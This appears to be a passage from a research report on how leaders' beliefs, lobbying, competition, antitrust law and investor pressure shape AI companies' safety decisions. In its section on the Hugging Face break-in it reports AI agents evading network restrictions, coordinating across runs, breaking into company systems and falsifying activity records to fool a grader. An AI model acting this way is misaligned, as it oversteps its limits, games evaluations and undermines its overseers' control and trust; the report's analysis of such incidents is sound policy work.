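The paper's title claims more than its design can show. Buyl and colleagues observed models and inferred their creators' influence. A Chinese model may differ from an American one because of its training text, the law, or the people who graded its answers, regardless of what its chief executive believes. Comparing American companies with each other removes some of these explanations, but differences in training data and graders could still account for the results. The researchers also had no neutral description of each figure to measure slant against. In the Grok case,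 outsiders could see the owner complain and then see the model's instructions and answers change, which is much better evidence of a leader's influence, though only at one company.

### Amodei, surveillance and chips

Amodei's belief that democracies should take priority may have influenced Anthropic's limit on surveillance and its campaign for chip export controls.

Anthropic declined requests from contractors who worked with the FBI and the Secret Service because of its limit on surveillance. White House officials complained that the company was making a "moral judgment" about police work, according to eWeek's *White House and Anthropic Clash Over AI Regulation*. Amodei's concern predates the quarrel, as he had warned about autocrats using AI for surveillance a year before it became public in September 2025. OpenAI wanted the same customers but forbade only "unauthorized" monitoring, which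 left room for lawful police work. Anthropic's restriction lost it sales and goodwill with no obvious commercial gain, though a reputation for principle may attract staff.

Amodei's support for chip controls is weaker evidence of conviction. He wants Congress to pass three bills that would tighten controls on chips and chip-making equipment, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). Such controls mainly cost the chipmaker Nvidia, and they slow Anthropic's Chinese rivals. Amodei may believe his argument, but he would have a reason to make it even if he didn't. Anthropic gave up more in September 2025, when it stopped selling to companies under majority Chinese ownership, wherever they were based. An executive told the *Financial Times* that this would cost Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

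In July 2025 *WIRED* published a message in which Amodei told his staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He admitted that the money would probably enrich "dictators" and that he was "not thrilled" about it, but he thought the company would struggle to stay at the frontier without Gulf capital. The message suggests that his objection to enriching dictators is sincere, because he had little reason to feign discomfort to his own employees. It also shows that he would set that objection aside when Anthropic might otherwise lose its place at the frontier.

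### Lobbying in California

A leader risks little by calling for regulation in general. Company letters about particular bills are more revealing, and companies wrote many about two California bills, both written by state senator Scott Wiener.

California's SB 1047 would have imposed safety duties on the developers of the most expensive models and let the state sue them. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that Congress should set such rules and that the bill would drive talent out of California. Google and Meta opposed it too. Anthropic first asked for amendments, including one to stop the state from suing before any harm had occurred. After the bill's sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, accepted many of them, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he was not certain. Elon Musk said that it was a tough call but that California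 should probably pass the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

Wiener's second bill, SB 53, mainly required disclosure. Anthropic endorsed it on 8 September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant with the state's rules if they already met federal or European ones. Opponents of state laws also tried to override them at the federal level, but the Senate voted 99–1 against one attempt in 2025, as The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI* recounts.

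Musk's support for SB 1047 is the hardest position to explain by self-interest, since xAI would have had to comply with the bill. Anthropic may have asked for amendments in its letters because it wanted a workable law, or because it wanted a weaker one it could take credit for.

### The 2026 elections

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI in the congressional elections. Leading the Future wanted light national regulation that would override state laws. Public First, whose main organisation is Public First Action, wanted stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave that side $20 million in February 2026. According to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), Andreessen and Horowitz, who run the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, each gave Leading the Future $25 million.

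| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent donors | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic, Dario Amodei |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Winners among the candidates it backed | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Primary for New York's 12th district | About $8 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for him |

The spending totals and counts of winners come from NDTV Profit, which reported them when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided. An independent tracker cited by Stan counted only $79 million in spending by AI super PACs, but it covered just House and Senate races.

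Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it spent mostly on safe seats in the general election. If its 48 candidates had an average 85% chance of winning without its money, about 41 would have won anyway. It did badly in contested races. Super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican who lost a Senate race in South Carolina, a state Trump had carried by 18 points.

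The New York primary was the clearest fight between Leading the Future and Public First. Leading the Future opposed Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law. He lost, although Public First, which backed him, outspent Leading the Future by almost two to one. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not gain an ally by defeating Bores.

The race also changed how donors behaved. Brockman withdrew his promise of a second $25 million to Leading the Future after OpenAI's employees protested, NDTV Profit reports. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that by then the networks were changing tactics as they faced a backlash from both parties.

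Public opinion probably mattered more than either network. In an exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Money may still buy access to the winners, and that access may be enough to stop a bill in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes.

### The argument over regulatory capture

In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending rules or regulators to serve the companies they should restrain. Sacks blamed Anthropic for a wave of state laws that he thought were hurting start-ups.

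Safety rules could favour large companies because many compliance costs do not depend on a company's size. A testing and reporting programme that costs $5 million a year takes 0.1% of revenue at a company that earns $5 billion, but 10% at one that earns $50 million. Frightened voters and officials might accept such rules without noticing that they protect large companies.

Amodei answered a week later that companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from SB 53's heavier duties. He argued that Anthropic had supported rules that bound itself and had no reason to harm start-ups, which were among its most important customers. He also cited the revenue Anthropic had given up by refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies.

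The exemption answers the charge about start-ups well, at least for that law. It does not address a suspicion about open models, which compete with those Anthropic and OpenAI sell. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) describes the two rivals as allies on that subject. Axios pointed out that Sacks has interests of his own, because he and others on the White House AI team came from Silicon Valley investing.

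Capture can also mean too little regulation. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), and the experts mainly feared that industry would obtain weak rules, no rules, or rules that served some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen described companies setting the agenda by steering officials towards some problems and away from others, thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, and ten mentioned influence over academic research. These counts show how many experts raised each method, not how much influence it has. By this wider definition, Leading the Future's campaign is at least as plausible an example of capture as Anthropic's.

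If the warnings were a strategy, it was working badly by late 2026. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, found people in both parties who wanted AI leaders to stop talking and saw them as a political liability. They objected to hearing the same executives promise prosperity and predict catastrophe. Senator Bernie Moreno accused Amodei of causing panic, according to Dir.bg's *Вашингтон към лидерите на ИИ индустрията*. Critics also complained that a bill drafted by Anthropic would override state laws, a step the company had previously opposed. Anthropic replied that it would accept this only if national standards were strong enough. Officials found OpenAI's proposals too vague and suspected they would serve to hold back the states.

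Amodei's November proposals met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic" (Terry, 2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*), and progressive Democrats called them too weak. This doesn't clear Anthropic of Sacks's charge, because the warnings could have been a strategy that failed. But Amodei kept repeating them after they had begun to annoy the people he needed to persuade, which is easier to understand if he believes them.

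### Telling conviction from interest

The most useful evidence would be a leader supporting a rule that hurts their own company more than its rivals. Massachusetts came close to providing such a case in July 2026. Anthropic endorsed a bill that required independent tests every six months and let the state's attorney general sue. Weeks later, OpenAI endorsed a version without either provision, Axios reported. The stricter bill would cost Anthropic more than the weaker one, but it might still have given Anthropic an advantage, because a company that already runs such tests would pay less to comply than one that doesn't.

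A change in a company's fortunes would also help show whether self-interest explains its leader's views. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help build its successor, while Anthropic is voluntarily trying only 14 days. He may think a longer wait is safe for Anthropic only if its rivals must wait too. But a compulsory wait would also tend to preserve the lead of whichever company was ahead. If Anthropic fell behind and he still supported the requirement, self-interest would be a much weaker explanation. Altman has already faced one such change, and he stopped supporting licensing once OpenAI had more to lose from it.

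Internal documents could provide stronger evidence. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition and consumer law, is investigating both companies and can demand their records. An email recommending a safety rule because smaller rivals could not afford it would support Sacks. Amodei's position would be stronger if the records showed that Anthropic expected the rule to hurt it most and backed it anyway.

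## Competition between AI companies

A chief executive who sincerely wants a stricter rule may still refuse to follow it alone. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did so too. It argued that pausing alone would only change who was in front and might let less careful developers catch up. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) treats this as a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all held back but each expects to gain by carrying on. The 2023 open letter calling for a pause, which Musk signed, drew tens of thousands of signatures, but no company paused.

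Each company may also believe that it is more careful than its rivals and should therefore stay ahead of them. They can't all be right, but each can use the belief to justify continuing to compete.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this problem into a small mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses how careful to be, knowing that care slows it down. The model has five quantities:

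- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and m.
- m is the spread of capability. When m is large, skill mostly decides the race. When it is small, a team can gain a lot by cutting corners.
- s is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- e is enmity, or how much each team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e.

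The team with the highest c − s wins, where c is its capability and s is its level of safety precautions. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so the losers' precautions don't affect the outcome.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then face the same choice and settle on the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, d. Its chance of winning rises by d/m. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains d × s × e / m. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that event its AI is now more likely to fail, which costs it d/n. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

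s = m / (n × e), or at 1 if the formula gives more than 1.

With m = 1 and e = 0.5, two teams choose a safety level of 1 / (2 × 0.5) = 1. Five teams choose 1 / (5 × 0.5) = 0.4, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 60%. Reducing safety adds as much to a team's chance of winning as before, but each team now wins only one time in five, so it seldom faces the extra risk it creates.

Armstrong and his co-authors also worked out what happens when teams know more. For the same m and e, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

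| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In the model, knowing how capable each team is makes the race more dangerous, because a team that knows it is weak has little to lose by taking risks. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team takes only as much care as its lead allows, and its safety level equals its lead divided by e. With e set at 0.5, a lead of 0.1 gives a safety level of 0.2, and a lead of 0.3 gives 0.6. These figures depend on the chosen values of m and e and are not forecasts, but the companies' own policies also link a company's caution to its lead.

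The model covers a single race, but real companies compete again with every release, so rivals may respond to one company's restraint with their own. The model also omits agreements between teams, although Armstrong and colleagues suggest them as a solution.

The model also leaves out liability, since a team suffers the same harm from a disaster whether it or another team causes it. If the team responsible also had to pay a penalty worth half as much as a success, and survived to pay it, the same calculation would give five teams a safety level of 0.8 instead of 0.4.

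Reputation is also missing, and Amodei's "Race to the Top" strategy depends on it. The strategy is for one company's good practices to push others to match them. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic, and he claims those companies soon take more interest in that practice. He is not a neutral source, but after Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, Altman made the same promise within days.

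In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to set this example, which makes others race too. In the model, a fifth team lowers everyone's safety level from 0.5 to 0.4 even if it joined with good intentions, which supports his objection. Amodei's strategy works only if the example does more good than the extra competitor does harm.

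### Policies that depend on what rivals do

OpenAI and Anthropic both address competition in their frontier safety frameworks. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it said "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI would have to confirm what the rival had done, announce the change publicly and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

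These conditions prevent OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but they still let that company influence how careful OpenAI is. The clause is reasonable if a rival's model has already made a danger so widespread that another model would add little to it. This is more plausible for hacking, since criminals could get help from either model, than for loss of control, since each model that might escape its developer's control is a separate danger.

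In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This closely resembles the race model's result that, when teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is only as careful as its lead allows.

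Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until the end of the week to lift its limits on military use or lose its Pentagon business on the same day that the company weakened its pledge to pause training. Competition explains the weaker pledge better than government pressure does, although the timing suggests that pressure may have been the reason. Hegseth was demanding an end to the usage restrictions, which Anthropic could have lifted without changing its pledge, and the company refused that demand.

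The timing of earlier changes also supports competition as the explanation. In October 2024, well before the quarrel, Anthropic had added a footnote that let it lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI adopted its similar clause without facing an ultimatum. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that promises binding only Anthropic made little sense while competitors pressed ahead.

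Government may still have contributed by not passing a law that bound Anthropic's rivals. Anthropic also complained that Washington had come to favour competitiveness over safety, which made such a law less likely. A company that expects a law like this can keep a strict safety promise for a year or two while it waits, but keeping it becomes much harder if the law never comes.

### OpenAI's pauses after the Hugging Face break-in

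If competition always won, no company would have slowed down in 2026. OpenAI did so after losing control of some of its own agents.

Between May and July, agents in OpenAI's training runs and hacking tests got around network restrictions and exchanged messages across runs that should have been separate. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that the agents broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and of Hugging Face's without a human directing the individual steps. After OpenAI wiped the agents' message board, the agents built a new one within days of the tests restarting.

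METR investigated the July attack and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, the agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of software break-ins, and altered records of their activity to trick the automated grader. The article says they were looking for answers at Hugging Face, while METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the grader worked.

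On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on models meant for release for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. In September it paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI's report linked the September pause to an agent that got past a network filter on 20 September and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to agents that probed US government websites during the summer.

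OpenAI has not said how much these pauses cost it. The August pause does not seem to have hurt the company much, because it still began to release GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, on 3 September. Shelving the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, probably hurt it more. OpenAI had planned to release that model in October, but in internal tests it did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do. Its rivals, meanwhile, kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and two more models on 9 November, as Tech Trenches notes. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Amodei's proposals, counts four Gemini 4 models that Google released between mid-October and 18 November.

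OpenAI had commercial reasons to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, although no law required it to. Its agents had just broken into another company, and a second break-in could have led to lawsuits and closer scrutiny from regulators. An agent that exceeds its authority is also a poor product. The episode shows that a company can pause while its rivals continue, but it is weaker evidence of whether OpenAI would pause over a danger that had not yet embarrassed it.

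Anthropic took similar steps that summer. It wrote on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. However, it had already found break-ins by its own models by then, so it may have been reacting to those rather than following OpenAI.

### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

Anthropic's six-week training delay is a better test of voluntary caution, because Amodei said no incident had prompted it. Outsiders cannot verify the original start date, but Anthropic described sacrifices besides lost time. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, it had already moved dozens of engineers from work on more capable models to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others. It had also found and fixed over 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems and built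 restricted computing clusters to make its models harder to steal.

Several things made the delay less damaging. Smaller-scale research continued and would make up part of the lost time, as UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) points out. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better, but only after releasing its two November models. It also benefits from the security work, which protects its most valuable property, its models, from theft.

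Earlier in the year, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from February to June. This delay was nearly three times as long as the one in November but attracted much less attention. Tech Trenches reports that in October Amodei estimated the Mythos delay had probably cost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

The 14-day wait before a new model is allowed to help build later ones is a much smaller step. Work on security, alignment and safety is exempt, and Anthropic decides which projects count as safety work. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the offer grossly inadequate. He assumes six more generations of Claude might follow once AI begins to improve itself. Six 14-day waits would add at most 84 days, and probably fewer, because researchers could keep using the previous model during each wait.

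Rivals did not immediately match either measure. A few hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and Brockman proposed their limits on superintelligence, which would bind OpenAI only if somebody defined and adopted them. The last of Google's run of releases came out twelve days before Anthropic announced its delay, so the run does not prove that Google refused to slow down, as is sometimes claimed. In early December, nobody could yet tell whether another company would follow.

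These steps all took weeks or a few months, about as long as the usual gap between the leading American companies. Competition seems to limit how long a company will wait, without ruling out waiting.

### Proposals to slow down together

A joint slowdown would let companies wait longer without falling behind one another. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) set out a plan for one in September. Amodei had thought earlier calls for a pause made little sense, because researchers could not learn much about controlling powerful models from the weak ones of 2023. He changed his mind because AI was speeding up its own development and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of misaligned agents would do. He feared that within six to twelve months such a group could take over much of the internet. He argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it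 to study current models.

His plan had three steps:

- Frontier AI companies admit embedded evaluators, who can check whether they keep their commitments.
- Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Altman agreed, Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis thought the direction was right but the details were unsettled. Agreeing committed them to little at that point, because only the first step required companies to do anything specific.

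By November Amodei was relying more on law, arguing that a single careless company could endanger everyone even if the others behaved well. The law he proposed would allow a regulator to block training and would require companies to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it, using it internally or selling it.

On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made a more technical proposal in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Developers would compare models by perplexity and agree on limits that none of them would cross until safety research reached a stated milestone. One milestone he suggests is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

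Perplexity is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the correct next token (a word or part of one). Researchers usually report its logarithm. *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) gives OpenAI's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model. OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% to 47%. OpenAI expects further major abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, where that probability would be about 50%.

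A limit on perplexity would apply before anyone had built the dangerous model, whereas a test of dangerous abilities needs a finished model. But perplexity measures only the initial stage of training. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although they came out almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training and from models that reason at length before answering, so a limit on perplexity alone would have missed it.

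The scores are also hard to compare. Companies divide text into tokens differently and train on different data, and OpenAI measured its scores on its own private code. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Microsoft's AI chief raised the comparison problem, and researchers at Google DeepMind added that a low score does not prove a model accurate. Pachocki did not suggest a first limit or a date, and no other developer had publicly agreed to the plan when he published it.

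Pachocki admitted that publishing the scores would show competitors where OpenAI stood. In the race model, companies take more risks when they know each other's capabilities. Yet they can't agree on a limit without a shared measurement. Publishing the scores therefore makes sense as a step towards an agreement, but it could make the race worse if no agreement follows.

### Antitrust law

American law may forbid the companies from agreeing on a pause. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they treat some kinds as illegal *per se*, whatever their justification. Felstead explains that an agreement between competitors to limit output is a standard example, and a joint pause has the form of an agreement to stop making products.

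Felstead compares several versions of a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the scheme, a developer would pause if its model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, and others would pause work on similar models. Letting each company decide for itself carries little legal risk but gives little assurance that anyone will stop. A formal contract between the companies gives more assurance but carries the most legal risk. A middle option is for each company to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and trigger the pauses. The features that make a pause credible, such as monitoring and penalties for breaking it, are also the best evidence that the companies made an illegal agreement.

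Safety may not be a defence to an antitrust claim. When a society of engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, the Supreme Court rejected the argument as contrary to the Sherman Act's basic policy. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mainly on outsiders. But a company's lawyers must also consider years of litigation and damages of three times the loss. Felstead argued in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) that fear of such lawsuits may also deter milder cooperation, such as joint safety testing.

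Congress could remove most of the antitrust risk of a joint pause by requiring companies to stop at stated thresholds, since they would be obeying a law rather than conspiring. Amodei has also asked for an antitrust waiver, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. The American Conservative calls his plan a cartel that would protect Anthropic from newer companies. The suspicion is reasonable, because a joint pause would let the leading companies keep selling their current models with less fear of being overtaken. Felstead supports only a narrow exemption, with conditions that prevent ordinary collusion.

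Antitrust law can help explain why AI companies have not agreed on a joint pause, but not why each continues at its present speed, since it does not prevent a company from slowing down alone.

### Verification and China

A company that stops developing new models needs to know that its rivals have stopped too. In July, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the US government to build the means for coordinated pacing, and Fortune (2026) connected the idea with nuclear arms control. The 1963 test ban treaty covered nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance, and left out underground tests, which they could not. The comparison is only partly apt because, as The New Indian Express points out, a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

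Amodei wants embedded evaluators mainly because they could tell the difference, but their independence is in doubt. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. It also reports that METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies, has received funding from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei. A rival deciding whether to trust Anthropic's pause might therefore want to choose its own inspectors, although these ties do not show that either evaluator would hide a breach.

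China makes both problems harder, because American law cannot bind its companies and American evaluators have no access to them. Sacks argues that a testing agency would handicap the United States against a country that will not accept the same constraints (Fortune, 2026). Amodei puts the American lead at six to twelve months at most. Anthropic's six-week delay is much shorter than that. But if six generations of models each had to wait the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require, the waits would total 12 to 18 months. The actual slowdown would be shorter, since research with older models could continue, but it might still use up much of the lead.

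Amodei proposes lengthening the US lead by restricting China's access to chips and protecting American models from theft. The New Indian Express objects that this asks the United States to slow down and pull further ahead at the same time. The newspaper describes a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 letter, in which two players decide whether to race or pause. In one outcome, the leader pauses while the other player sprints to catch up. In the model, the trailing player stops sprinting if it comes to fear a catastrophe more, but not if its chips are cut off.

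If that is right, persuading Chinese developers and officials of the danger would do more to bring about a joint slowdown than export controls, and evidence from incidents such as the Hugging Face attack might help. The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the two governments also use their talks to prepare ways of verifying limits. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a precedent from 1987, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites.

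## Investors and financial targets

Even if all frontier AI companies agreed to wait, each would still have to pay for its computers. Investors supply much of that money and expect growth in return. AI companies are too few and too new for a statistical study of how this pressure affects their safety decisions, but researchers have studied financial pressure and safety in other industries.

### Evidence from other industries

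Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005). To meet an earnings target, about 80% said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance, and more than half said they would delay a new project even if the delay cost the company some long-term value. The questions were hypothetical, but executives had little reason to exaggerate their willingness to hurt their own shareholders.

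Companies have good reason to fear missing a financial target. eBay's shares once fell 22% after its quarterly earnings missed analysts' forecasts by one cent, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017).

In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) tested whether this fear leads to injuries by comparing analysts' forecasts with the injury records that American workplaces sent to the federal safety regulator from 2002 to 2011. Their sample covered 868 companies and 35,350 yearly workplace records, according to MEC&F Expert Engineers' *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017).

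OHS Insider's *New study finds efforts meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety* reports that about one worker in 24 suffered an injury or illness in a year at companies that met or just beat financial forecasts, compared with one in 27 at companies that missed the forecasts or beat them comfortably. That difference amounts to about 46 more injuries or illnesses a year in a workforce of 10,000. After allowing for other differences between the companies, Caskey and Ozel put the increase in the rate at 5–15%.

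Injuries were most common at companies that only just met their forecasts, where managers are most likely to have strained to reach the target. Those companies also had heavier workloads and unusually large cuts in discretionary spending. If poor performance alone caused the injuries, companies that missed their forecasts should have had the most.

A shortage of cash has a similar effect. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) found that injury rates rose with a company's debt and after sudden cash shortfalls, and fell after windfalls. Careless managers might both borrow too much and neglect safety, but that would not explain why injuries fell after windfalls, so the money itself probably matters. An earlier draft, *The Effect of Firm Finances on Workplace Safety* (2013), found that cash shocks had more effect at heavily indebted companies.

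Wardlaw explained in Canadian Occupational Safety's *Debt linked to workplace injuries* that companies short of cash often pay lenders at the expense of claims whose value is harder to measure or comes later. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that workplace safety also got worse when lenders gained influence over companies that had broken their loan terms.

In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), the economist Nancy Rose studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that less profitable ones had more accidents and other safety incidents, especially among the smaller carriers.

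In all these industries, a cut in safety spending raises profit immediately, while the added risk may not cause harm for years, if ever. Suppose a $20 million annual check prevents a 2% yearly chance of a $2 billion accident. On average, the check saves $40 million a year, twice its cost. But a manager who skips it for three years has a 94% chance of saving $60 million without an accident, and will then look better than a colleague who paid for it.

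However, *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found fewer injuries at companies with more analyst coverage, particularly where internal governance was weak or unions were rare. Analysts' scrutiny may therefore improve safety even if their forecasts harm it. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw also found that injuries fell after private equity firms bought companies, although such buyouts usually add debt. They suggest that leaving the stock market relieved managers of short-term pressure.

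Scrutiny probably works best when outsiders can count injuries. Analysts can see when an AI company delays a release, but they cannot easily see when it skips or shortens a test.

### Anthropic's revenue and commitments

Anthropic's finances are the best documented of any AI company's because it had to disclose them before its shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Most of the figures below come from finanzen.net's *Anthropic-IPO* (2026), a German report on the listing. The annualised revenue figure comes from HeadTopics' *Anthropic raises $81.31 billion in record IPO, largest stock-market debut ever*, and the cash figure comes from Mowshowitz.

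| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue, January to September 2026 | $33.2 billion (about $2.5 billion a year earlier) |
| Operating result, second quarter | Profit of $974 million |
| Operating result, third quarter | Loss of $567 million |
| Annualised revenue at the end of October | $81 billion |
| Cash on hand before the listing | $131 billion |
| Payments due in the year after 30 September | $71 billion |
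| All contractual commitments | $901 billion, about half of it due by the end of 2030 |

Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, but Mowshowitz explains that the loss came from revaluing notes as the company's shares rose, not from spending. Anthropic's cash would cover the next year's payments almost twice, so it is not starved of cash, unlike the companies in Cohn and Wardlaw's study.

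Anthropic warned that slower growth could strain its finances and raise the risk of default, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Customers mostly pay for what they use, while many of Anthropic's infrastructure costs are fixed. One set of agreements with Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI, will cost Anthropic about $3.1 billion a month once all the computing capacity is available, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports.

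Anthropic's annualised revenue grew by $10 billion in October. If a six-week delay pushed back all growth at that rate by six weeks, the company would take in about $1.25 billion less a month, while its payments to SpaceX would stay the same. The actual loss should be smaller because existing models would continue to attract customers.

However, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that Anthropic attributes its customers' usage, and so its revenue, to new models. Anthropic described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as inherent to staying at the frontier. Mowshowitz called its growth of 45% over the third quarter "not good", although that would be strong growth in most other industries. He blamed the result partly on users' dislike of several Claude models and on the strength of OpenAI's Astra.

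Two customers bring in about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) says they are widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft, both of which supply Anthropic with computing power and develop competing models. A customer of that size could press for an earlier release or a looser restriction, though no public evidence shows that either company has done so. Anthropic depends less on any other customer, since 11,900 of them spent at least $100,000 in the year to September.

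### What Anthropic told investors about safety

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October to sell shares. On the cover, it warns buyers that, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Investors who buy the shares therefore accept that a safety decision may reduce their returns, but the cover does not specify how much the company will give up.

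According to Wang and Soni, who reviewed a draft in September, Anthropic told investors that the returns on its safety work were unclear and that it had to divide limited funds among computing power, staff and safety. It also told them that it believed the market would reward trustworthy AI. American courts rarely hold a company liable for such general optimism, so the statement about unclear returns is better evidence of what Anthropic expects. The draft did not disclose how much Anthropic spent on safety, but the company had said separately that safety took up roughly 6% of its research computing in one sampled week in July.

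Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic devoted 93 of the filing's 335 pages to risks, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's prospectus. Length is weak evidence of candour, because companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. One of the more specific warnings is that a serious incident at any frontier AI company could lead to a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt Anthropic too. That risk gives Anthropic a commercial reason to want its rivals to be careful.

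Mowshowitz reads the filing as committing Anthropic to admit embedded evaluators even if other companies don't, but to slow down further only if the whole industry does. He also takes it to mean that the business depends on using AI to build better AI, and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Amodei wants a legal waiting period before a new model can be used to help build its successor, which would slow that work. Shareholders may tolerate the proposal because it would slow rivals as well.

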